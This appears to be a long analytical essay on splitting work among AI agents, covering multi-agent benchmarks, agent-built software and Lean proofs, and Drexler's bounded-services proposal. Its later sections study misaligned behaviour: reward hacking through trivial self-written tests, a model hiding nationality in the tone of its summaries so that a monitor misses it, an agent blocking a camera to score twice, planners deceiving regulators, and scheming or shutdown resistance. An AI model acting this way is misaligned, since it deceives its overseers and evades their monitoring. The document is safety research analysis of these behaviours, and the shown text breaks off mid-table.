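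The bridge explanation is plausible, but Yuan and colleagues reached it by examining runs whose results they already knew, and they report the average number of bridges for only one of the four benchmarks. A stronger test would use the graph to predict which tasks a team should do. *AdaptOrch* (Yu, 2026) takes a step towards this by choosing a team's structure based on a predicted graph. It reports gains of 12% to 23% over fixed structures, though with small and older models.

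### How many agents

Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of agents that SAIGE could use with DeepSeek.

| Maximum number of agents | Research reports | Everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5 | 53.6 |
| 2 | 51.2 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 55.0 | 69.3 |
| 4 | 55.2 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 52.9 | 67.3 |
| 6 | 53.7 | 64.0 |

Scores peaked at four agents. The everyday tasks averaged 2.82 bridges, and cutting at every one would give 3.82 pieces on average, so a fifth agent usually had no natural piece to work on. On the research reports, six agents also read more than twice as many tokens as four did.

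Deeper recursion did not help either. When subagents could create their own subagents, the score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.4, and a third level reduced it to 63.2. Research scores fell less, from 55.2 to 54.9 and then 52.2. Extra levels had helped recursive language models find matching pairs of lines, but that task consists of many small, separate judgements.

The best number of agents can be higher than four. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents using two Google models. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved little beyond five.

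Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web development tasks. As teams grew, tokens per agent fell, reached their lowest point at around eight agents for most tasks, and then rose. They describe this low point as the most efficient team size.

But tokens per agent is a misleading measure of efficiency, because dividing a fixed amount of work among more agents automatically lowers it. Suppose a program takes 64 units of work however many agents share it, and coordinating *n* agents takes another *n*² units. The total is 64 + *n*² units, or 64/*n* + *n* per agent.

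| Agents | Total cost | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 8 | 128 | 16 |
| 32 | 1,088 | 34 |

Token use per agent is lowest with eight agents, although together they use about twice as many tokens as one agent. Total token use also rose with team size in the experiment. This part of the study shows that coordination takes more tokens as teams grow, but not which team size is best, because it did not measure the quality of the programs.

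Coordination can take a lot of work because the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 32 agents form 496. Sending everything through a coordinator reduces this to one channel per agent. Wu, Liang and Hu tested a team with a coordinator on five small web applications. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It used about as many tokens as Claude Code but took a third longer.

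### Coding agents that have to cooperate

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents a different feature to add to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy, knew only its own feature and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two versions and tested both features. They had written joint solutions to make sure that the features were compatible, but in 77.3% of the 652 tasks, the solutions the researchers had written for each feature separately conflicted.

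When two agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 each added one of two features, they succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent adding both. Letting the agents exchange messages made their edits conflict much less often but did not make the pairs more successful.

Two agents can edit different lines and still write code that doesn't work together. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a more basic failure, in which two agents edited the same lines. One warned that there would be a conflict if the other added a certain heading and both agents' entries. The other said it would add all of them, and did. Agents also left questions unanswered, broke promises about what they would change and misjudged what their partners were planning.

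CooperBench deliberately splits overlapping work between agents. Parnas's approach would assign both changes to the module that contains the shared code. The results therefore show that messages between agents do little to repair a badly chosen division, at least with the models of late 2025.

Newer models coordinate differently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents that each spent 12 hours building a game. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, agents proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but the groups accepted few, often because the changes conflicted. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the groups accepted most changes, mainly because agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Telling the agents to form particular teams, or to take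 assignments from a chief executive, made little difference.

Searching for security flaws requires much less coordination, since an agent that misses one flaw doesn't spoil another agent's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects and share their findings on a forum. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens, and about half of its findings were outside the code assigned to the separate agents. Within that code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token.

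Another of Anthropic's experiments isolates the problem of information being spread among agents. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts known to only one agent showed which was right. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. After discussion, groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. The drug company has the same problem when one toxicologist's result should outweigh what everyone else believes about a molecule.

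More capable models do not always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports that groups using OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible joint result, while groups using the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Both had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing corrected this. An explicit protocol roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill to cooperate.

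### General models on fixed budgets

Nearly all the modules in these experiments were general models with different instructions. The results are therefore weak evidence about modules that are narrow in capability. A team of copies of one model has the drawbacks of dividing the work without any of the advantages that Drexler expects from specialised training.

Kim and colleagues tested mixes of stronger and weaker models on web searches. Centralised teams did worse on average when they included weaker models. In all three model families, strong subagents with a weak coordinator did better than weak subagents with a strong coordinator, although the differences were small. This is some evidence against proposals to have a large general model direct small, cheap ones, but the weaker models in the test were also general and had no special training for their subtasks.

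Most of the teams also had no chance to improve with practice. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a group of specialised agents, all using the Llama 3.1 model, that initially solved 15.9% of a set of mathematics problems. After adapting through practice problems, the group solved 57%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent using the same model. The agents' roles came mostly from instructions, so a team may be able to learn a good division of labour without specialised models.

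Fixed budgets make a comparison fairer, but they can hide a team's main practical advantage, which is speed. A company with a deadline might pay four times as much to have four subagents read documents at once. Kim and colleagues' budgets may also have been less equal than they intended. They report that single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams, although overall success rates were nearly the same. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens in total. If so, extra computing may explain part of the teams' gain in financial analysis, and their losses in Minecraft are even more striking because they happened despite the extra computing.

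Better models could change these results in either direction. They make coordination easier, as the differences between Claude models suggest, but they also let a single agent do more of the work well by itself. If Kim and colleagues' threshold holds even roughly, teams will improve results on fewer tasks as models get better. A company might still accept worse results and divide interdependent work so that people can inspect what passes between the parts.

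## Software and proofs built by teams of agents

In the controlled comparisons, researchers measured how well agents shared a given task. Developers who want a large project finished can also change how they set the task until agents can share it. In 2026, several described doing this for compilers, browsers, databases and mathematical proofs. Their accounts rarely compare the team with a matched single agent, so they are weak evidence that a team did better than one agent would have. They are more useful for learning what made the work divisible.

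### A compiler and its tests

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language in two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build Linux for three kinds of processor.

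The agents had no coordinator. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. Each session began with no memory of earlier work and relied on notes from earlier sessions.

This was enough at first because C compilers have ready-made test suites of many small programs with known correct results. An agent could pick a failing test, fix the problem and see the test pass without consulting anyone. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, to compile.

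Then the agents got stuck trying to compile the kernel, the core of Linux, because it was one huge test instead of hundreds of small ones. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents got no further than one would have.

Carlini divided the task again with the help of GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Agents with different selections found different bugs and could again work at the same time.

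If one file out of 1,024 triggers a bug, repeatedly halving the selection finds it in ten builds. But some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled two particular files together. If a split puts those files in different halves, both halves pass. A random tenth of the kernel includes both files only about 1% of the time. Carlini needed an additional search method to find such pairs.

The method requires a trusted tool that already does the whole job and a standard format for compiled files, so that the output of two compilers can go into one program. Most projects have neither, but rewriting an existing program in another language comes close, because developers can compare the new program with the old one. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 copies of an early Claude Fable 5 did most of the translation of Bun, a tool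 for running JavaScript, into Rust. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000.

Tests were better at separating the agents' goals than the code. Late in the compiler project, new features and bug fixes often broke working code, and stricter testing did not fully solve this. The agents also failed to make one component small enough to meet Linux's size limit on x86 processors, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

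Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. According to Willison's summary of the review in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner found a competent textbook implementation of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce. Textbooks also explain how to divide a compiler into stages, so the agents did not have to invent a design.

### Planners and workers

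Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a less well-defined project, in which Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, used hundreds of agents to build a web browser. At first the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, which an agent had to lock before updating. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Replacing the locks helped, but the agents still made small, safe changes and left the difficult problems to other agents.

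Carlini's agents also had equal status, but each claimed tasks in a separate file, so they didn't have to queue for one lock. More importantly, they could see from the failing tests what needed doing, including the hard parts. Cursor's agents, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what a browser needed next, and nobody was responsible for the whole.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that followed. In one, a planner wrote a complete plan, which a lead agent carried out with workers' help. This was too rigid, because the plan couldn't adapt to new problems and everyone waited for the slowest worker. Next, a single lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged the work continuously. With so many roles, it began doing the work itself, assigned too few tasks and declared the project finished too early.

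In the final design, a main planner divides the goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, without contact with other workers, and then reports to the planner that requested the work. The report includes results, concerns and unexpected findings, so a worker's discovery can change the plan.

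Lin's team also stopped requiring every change to be error-free. With that requirement, a single typo could halt the whole system, because many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and get in one another's way. The final system allowed a small, steady number of errors and relied on other agents to fix them.

The browser could display sites such as Wikipedia, but the program was not very modular, even though Cursor had divided the work of writing it. In *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), Software Improvement Group, a company that sells code analysis, rated its maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of the systems the company sees. Changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system, partly because the components were tightly connected.

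The project's size, more than three million lines of code by Software Improvement Group's count, also doesn't show that it needed hundreds of agents. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a 20,000-line browser that one person and one agent built in three days. It was simpler, but it could also display web pages, and the person could keep the whole design in mind.

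### Who decides each question

Cursor later tested an improved system on a more exact task. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes giving agents the 835-page manual for SQLite and asking them to build a working database in Rust. The agents had no access to SQLite's code, its tests or the internet. Cursor graded the result with a test suite they didn't know about, which contained millions of database queries.

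The old and new systems used the same models and had the same amount of time. After four hours, the new system's databases answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, while the old system's answered 11% to 77%. Every version the new system built eventually reached 100%. The difference was clearest with xAI's Grok 4.5, where Cursor stopped the old system's run before two hours had passed because it was getting out of control.

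| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted in about two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Clashes between changes over the whole run | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Clashes in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Main components of the program | 54 | 9 |

The old system's 54 components included three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries, because planners had unknowingly duplicated work. In the new system, planners make the design decisions themselves and must ensure that the same question isn't decided in two branches of the work. They record their decisions in shared documents that the code refers to. This is close to Parnas's advice to give each decision to one module. Cursor made several other changes at the same time, including adding a neutral agent that settles clashes, so the experiment doesn't show how much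 the change to the planners' role contributed.

Exact instructions also made it possible to use cheaper workers. With GPT-5.5 in every role, the workers cost $9,373. When Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 did the work, the workers cost $411, and the database still passed every test. Kim and colleagues had found that weak subagents with a strong coordinator did worse than strong subagents with a weak coordinator. But The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 scores about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, so Cursor's cheaper workers were not especially weak.

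The agents may have relied on more than the manual. SQLite's code is public and widely used, so the models had probably learned a lot about its design in training. A team writing a new kind of database from an equally long manual might have had more trouble agreeing on a design.

### Lemmas as exact interfaces

Mathematical proofs can have still more exact specifications. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which a computer can check every step. Suppose some agents have to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. They can split this into two lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a larger one:

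1. *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 2.
2. *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 3.

Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, the lemmas together imply the result. One agent can prove the first lemma and another the second without seeing each other's proofs. In the self-driving car, the planner could fail because the list of objects left out the woman behind the van. Leaving out the lemmas' proofs can't make the final step fail, because that step uses only their statements, although a proof might contain an idea that another agent could reuse.

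*Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that checks how a proof is split into lemmas as well as the proof of each lemma. Before agents start on a set of lemmas, the agent that proposed them must prove in Lean that they imply the larger result. This check catches a missing lemma immediately, but not a false one. For example, an agent could propose to prove that *n*³ − *n* is always divisible by 6 by showing that it is always divisible by 2 and by 9. The check would pass, because any number divisible by both 2 and 9 is divisible by 6. But no agent could prove the second lemma, because when *n* is 2, *n*³ − *n* is 6, which is not divisible by 9.

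### From plan to finished proof

The best-documented large example is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents took 11 days in August 2026 to write a version that Lean could check. The Lean version contains 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

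Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains the plan, which has four main steps:

1. If the theorem were false, a counterexample would define an unusual equation called a Frey curve.
2. A theorem of Barry Mazur's shows that a certain algebraic structure attached to this curve cannot break into simpler parts.
3. Wiles's argument, which starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, shows that the curve corresponds to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetrical function.
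4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's then implies that a modular form of a particular type exists. No such form exists, so there can be no counterexample.

The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps every theorem statement in a shared graph and links each one to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could see from the graph what to prove next. Prove2Me also stores each proof in a separate file, so agents could work in parallel without editing the same files.

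Choosing the statements to prove took judgement. On the fourth day, one agent checked another's estimate that a lemma would take a few days, and found that the proof would need Ribet's theorem, which the agents expected to take months. The lemma was stated exactly, but it covered a whole class of curves when the agents needed only the Frey curve. The agent found a shortcut that worked for that curve but not for the rest of the class.

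Agents also checked most statements before anyone tried to prove them, and found several that were false. On the fifth morning, their plan allowed one to three more weeks for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. Once all the pieces were ready, Lean verified the complete proof, and another program confirmed that the proof's final statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library.

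People at Anthropic wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasional comments about priorities. The agents wrote the other statements, building on some existing human-written Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise a more modern proof, notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the agents took the four main steps from a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. So mathematicians had already chosen how to divide the proof at the top level, where a mistake would have been most damaging. Wiles had spent a year repairing a gap in the argument.

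In another project, people also made many of the lower-level choices. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues wrote a detailed plan and about 20,000 lines of Lean for a proof about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions (*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, 2026). An AI system called Gauss then completed the proof in five days. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) points out that Gauss's success depended on almost two years of human planning and preparation.

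### A thousand agents

Anthropic repeated the Fermat project without Prove2Me, using one lead agent and 999 helpers. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one seventh as long. But they started with more help, because Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate statements to prove on the way to the theorem and 47 lemmas already proved in the first project.

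The Russian report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how the lead divided the work. The lead first assigned 16 or 17 agents to each statement. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The lead then postponed the 47 that helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly all the agents to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes.

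The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers, who split it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on everyday tasks, performance fell when there were more than four agents or even a second level of delegation. Different models may explain some of this contrast, but the exact statements in Lean probably explain more. A misunderstanding can grow as people or agents pass instructions down ten levels, whereas Lean checks at every level that the results fit together.

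AI can also contribute when there is no published proof to follow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day by running several checkers. Lean could verify the result quickly regardless of how much of the strategy came from Alpöge and how much from Claude.

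This kind of check supports Drexler's idea that people can use opaque modules safely if they control what comes out. People can rely on a proof that Lean has verified without trusting the agent or understanding how the agent found it. But Lean doesn't check what agents do while they work. Anthropic therefore kept the 1,000 agents off the internet, screened each command before it ran, and had a separate monitor review their actions.

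### When the specification is wrong

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. This was a small problem for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the final statement is one line and the agents could not have reached it by proving irrelevant lemmas. The problem is bigger for a textbook, where readers care about hundreds of statements.

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues had agents translate a 500-page mathematics textbook into Lean. The project took a week and about 30,000 agent runs, and cost roughly $100,000. Some agents translated the definitions and theorem statements in each chapter, others supplied the proofs, and reviewers compared the statements with the book. The agents formalized all 340 target definitions and results, including proofs of the results.

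Agents working on different parts of the book wrote two definitions of the same complicated operation, and both were wrong. Other agents then proved the lemmas that happened to hold under these definitions. When a lemma was false, they reported counterexamples but did not trace the problem to the definitions. Reviewers may have made the problem worse by rejecting changes that would break existing proofs. Each agent was doing its own job, but many of them relied on the same faulty definition.

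Managing the agents was also difficult. When Gloeckle and colleagues required agents to document what was blocking them, some became "LLM bureaucrats" who explained why someone else had to act first. With looser rules, agents took more initiative but duplicated more work. The agents assigned to look for project-wide problems missed the deeper ones. The researchers interrupted the run several times to have other agents investigate the state of the project and set new priorities.

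### Work without an early check

The compiler tests let agents judge each fix immediately, but a fix for one test could break another, so the fixes were not independent. SQLite's manual helped agents work separately by describing how each part should behave. A correctly stated lemma makes a piece of work both independent and easy to check, which helps explain why 750 agents could work on one theorem.

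A drug company can create similar conditions for some of its work. It can ask its chemists for a molecule that binds to a chosen protein at a low concentration and leaves 50 other proteins alone. The chemists don't need to know why the biologists chose the protein, and a laboratory can test each molecule within weeks.

However, the laboratory can't test whether a molecule that meets this specification will help patients. *Turing Agent* requires proof that the pieces would add up to the whole before anyone works on them, while the drug company learns whether they do only at the end, in a clinical trial.

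Strategy and management mostly consist of judgements like this. A director can give each department a measurable target, but no test shows in advance that meeting all the targets will make the company successful. Targets also leave things out. Cursor's browser displayed web pages but was very hard to change, and the reviewers in Gloeckle and colleagues' work protected proofs that rested on a bad definition.

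Cursor used several reviewers, each with different information or a different underlying model, as a partial substitute for an exact check. Together they caught more than any one of them did alone. Reviewers like these could also help a drug company by exposing weak evidence or a forgotten side effect. They couldn't settle whether the company's plan is right, because they would all rely on the same incomplete knowledge of the disease.

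Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not carry over to jobs such as planning a wedding. Even if it does, these jobs are harder to divide because there is no checker for the results. For strategic decisions, people rely instead on someone who knows most of the programme and can notice when a department is meeting its target at the programme's expense. If a company splits that person's job among modules, it may not learn that the split was a bad one until the trial fails.

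## Whether the planner can itself be bounded

A company could make an AI coordinator responsible for knowing the whole programme. Splitting the work makes each piece easier, but the coordinator still has to decide what the pieces are, what order to do them in, and what to do when their results conflict. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo suspected that a system able to make these decisions for any new task might be the kind of agent that Drexler wants to avoid.

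Ngo accepts that developers can train many services to stay bounded and short-sighted, but doubts that this works for a coordinator that allocates other services on a large scale. To combine modules for unfamiliar tasks, the coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning skill. It would probably also need arbitrarily long episodes (the periods over which training adds up a system's rewards) to carry out and monitor complex plans. A translator's episode can end with the passage, while a coordinator's might last as long as the drug programme. If the coordinator pursues a goal of its own, good modules make it more dangerous because it can use them for that goal.

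The objection is weak when the coordinator has little to decide. For example, a coordinator needs no high-level planning to send 40 animal reports to 40 subagents and take the lowest dose they return. The objection matters most for decisions like which protein to choose.

### Choices that only distant results can judge

The agents that solved the Tower of Hanoi only had to carry out a strategy people had given them. A planner for a ten-year drug programme has to choose the strategy, and may wait years to learn whether it chose well.

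Suppose a planning module has to choose between two proteins, and the company rewards it if the chemists find a molecule that binds to the chosen protein within a year. The probabilities here are invented:

| | Binding molecule found within a year | Such a molecule becomes a drug | Overall chance of a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protein A** | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| **Protein B** | 40% | 20% | 8% |

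The module learns to choose protein A, which is more likely to earn it a reward but less likely to lead to a drug. The later modules may then all do their tasks correctly. One improves the molecule's binding, another correctly reports that it is safe, and a third recruits patients on schedule. In year eight, the trial shows that blocking protein A has no effect on the disease.

The company could instead reward the planner for the final result, but the planner would learn very slowly. Fifty complete programmes with each protein would produce about one drug from protein A and four from protein B, and no company runs a hundred programmes to choose between two proteins. Rewarding only the final result also leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies this as a cause of degenerate shortcuts in long tasks. For example, a planner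 rewarded for getting a drug approved might learn to hide side effects from the regulator.

Extra resources and resistance to shutdown can also help a planner achieve its goal within a ten-year episode. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond its training episodes. Such goals could give it a reason to fake good behaviour to gain power. He thinks this can happen even with short episodes, if developers design them to produce long-term planning.

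The company therefore needs good judgement about the distant future from a system that it would rather not train on distant results.

### A dangerous plan from a bounded planner

Suppose the company has such a planner, and each run lasts an hour. This limits the time spent planning, but the plan can still cover ten years. Dai asks whether a bounded service could return a plan that cures cancer and also causes human extinction, a question that depends on this difference.

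In the comments on Shah's summary of Drexler, Dai imagined someone in a hurry to build a general agent who removes whatever makes the planner's output suitable for human readers and optimises the planner to write plans that machines carry out directly. Shah thought dangerous subgoals would be easier to fix in a plan than in a planner, tentatively reasoning that the planner would include them only if someone told it to maximise an outcome, and that a user could instead ask it to interpret a request pragmatically. Shah also suggested that checking plans might become normal practice if it turned out to be easy enough.

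Dai found these points hard to follow. Shah later made the case more concrete by comparing a planner connected to a separate executor with an agent trained end to end on one long-term goal. The end-to-end agent produces no plan for anyone to read, and it may not let its developers change its goal. With the planner and executor, people can read the plan before the executor acts, or test it against a model that predicts what humans would approve of.

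Whether reading the plan helps depends on the kind of danger in it. If one step is to kidnap test subjects, any reader will stop the plan. But suppose the plan is to treat tumours with an engineered virus, and every step is ordinary laboratory work. The virus could mutate and spread among healthy people, but nothing in the plan describes this danger, and the planner may not have considered it. A reviewer has to work it out from knowledge of viruses.

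Dai had raised a similar difficulty earlier in the discussion, after Shah suggested that some services could estimate how disruptive a new technology would be. Dai answered that there was little data to train them on, and that a narrow system could easily miss consequences that had no precedent. Dai thought a general reasoner might do better, but if one existed, it could replace many of the narrow services, and AI would already have produced many risky technologies. Shah had no detailed account of how to build a service that could make these estimates. If Dai is right, whoever checks the planner needs an understanding nearly as broad as the planner's.

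A ten-year plan also can't spell out everything in advance. An instruction such as "after the toxicity tests, continue with the most promising molecule" leaves an important decision to whoever carries it out, so reviewers approve the plan without seeing that decision.

Shah's reply is a good reason to keep planning separate from action and to require plans that people can read. The developer Dai imagines has dropped the requirement for readable plans, and the planner's one-hour limit does not prevent that.

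### Plans written to persuade

Reading a plan is much less useful if the planner wrote it to win approval. Drexler takes up this problem in his 2019 report by distinguishing two ways to optimise advice. Suppose a planner can offer either of these plans, again with invented numbers:

| | Value if the company adopts it | Chance that the company adopts it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan with an honest description** | 100 | 50% | 50 |
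| **Plan with a flattering description** | 60 | 95% | 57 |

A planner that developers optimise for results will offer the flattering plan, because the client is more likely to adopt it, which raises its expected value. Drexler proposes optimising instead for the results a plan would have *if the client adopted it*. The planner then compares 100 with 60 and offers the plan worth 100. Manipulating the client's choice would not improve a plan's score, because the score no longer depends on the chance of adoption.

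This removes one reason for deception, but not all. If misleading the regulator would make a plan work better once adopted, the deception raises the plan's value given adoption, so the planner still has a reason to include it. Drexler says that avoiding harmful options depends on the quality of both the options and their assessment. He also expects competition to favour advisers that tell clients what they like to hear, much as it favours news stories that attract attention whether or not they are true.

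### Dividing the planning as well

Drexler accepts that useful planning systems would look dangerous by the usual criteria. An AI system that designs complex products has to model the outside world, make plans and talk to people, which are the abilities that worry Bostrom. Drexler argues that a system can have these abilities without having an open-ended goal. Engineering design uses limited materials, time and money to achieve a limited goal, and finding out what people want is part of the design task.

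Drexler's more recent work applies the same idea to planning in general. In *The Open Agency Model*, he says drug development suits a structured organisation of AI systems, but he accepts single agents for driving and board games. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from January 2026, compares this organisation to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which no single person understood everything.

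Every six months, the directors of the drug programme might ask several models to independently propose plans for the rest of the programme. Other models would criticise the plans, looking for weak evidence and overlooked risks, and the directors would use these criticisms to choose a plan. Modules would then carry out the next stage with fixed budgets and deadlines, and monitoring systems would compare the results with the plan's predictions.

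Each proposing model is bounded in that its run ends when it delivers a plan. The directors discard most of the plans, and a model whose plan they reject has no continuing project to defend. But each plan can cover ten years and contain the dangers Dai described.

Competition and criticism are checks on the planner. They work best if the models have different weaknesses, and Drexler asks for diverse ones. He argues that collusion is difficult among systems assigned to compete with and criticise one another. But he also allows large, arbitrarily capable models to fill any or all of the roles. If these were copies of one model, they could miss the same flaw in a plan without colluding.

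Fixed budgets limit how much harm any one module can do before somebody looks at the results, but they don't bound the planner, which decides what all the modules will do.

Scheduled revision limits how long the company follows a bad plan. Drexler argues that getting an AI system to accept correction isn't a problem when plans already include steps for revising them. That seems right for decisions such as how many chemists to assign to a project. But revising the plan doesn't help once a virus has left the laboratory, and a six-month review can't show that the company chose the wrong protein if the evidence will take eight years to arrive.

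The strongest bound in this design is that the directors hold the long-term goal. To pursue something for years, an agent needs a goal, an understanding of its situation, an ability to plan and a means of acting, but these can come from different sources. A driver using satellite navigation chooses the destination and drives, while the system works out the route. If the driver decides to go home instead, the system plans that route. Similarly, the directors keep the goal of curing the disease from one review to the next, and each planning model receives it only as part of a request.

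A planner can know a great deal and think decades ahead without being the agent that pursues the goal. This separation could fail if training leaves the planner with aims of its own that distort its plans, and reviewers might find a slight, consistent bias very hard to detect. It could also fail if the company lets a model choose among the plans, because the programme as a whole would then be a unified agent that acts in stages.

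### Training on approval instead of results

Drexler's design leaves largely open how a planner becomes good at judging distant consequences. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training method that addresses this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted.

The method changes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training for an action at step *i* takes account of all the rewards from then until the final step *T*:

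r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

MONA uses only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval of the action, *a_i*:

r_i + a_i

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be in the long run, and must not depend on what happens afterwards. In the drug example, experienced biologists could approve the choice of protein B on the day the planner makes it, because they think the protein has better prospects in patients. The planner learns to make far-sighted choices, but the foresight comes from the biologists.

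The purpose is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system prepares in one step to collect an undeserved reward in a later one. Farquhar and colleagues created three situations where this could happen.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them, but not directly for making the tests thorough. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model had learned to write useless tests. Asked for a program to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned every list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned lower rewards in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

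The second situation involved invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues had biased the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was

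0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The model with ordinary training scored higher than that. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor checking for mentions of nationality caught almost none of this. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

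In these two experiments, both models received the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward for the second step could influence what the model learned to do in the first. This is good evidence that short-sighted training can remove an incentive that a monitor fails to catch, though each task had only two steps.

The third situation was longer but much simpler. An agent on a four-by-four grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera first could push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that the agent cheated in 91.5% of attempts after ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

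### How much depends on the overseer

Farquhar and colleagues got the 99.9% figure with an ideal overseer. They first computed a policy that solves the puzzle in the intended way, then based the overseer's approval on that policy. Nobody can do this for a drug programme, because a company that already had the right policy would not need a planner.

Heath replaced the ideal overseer with simple learned overseers that estimate how likely an action is to lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. The table compares the best learned overseers with the earlier results.

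| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
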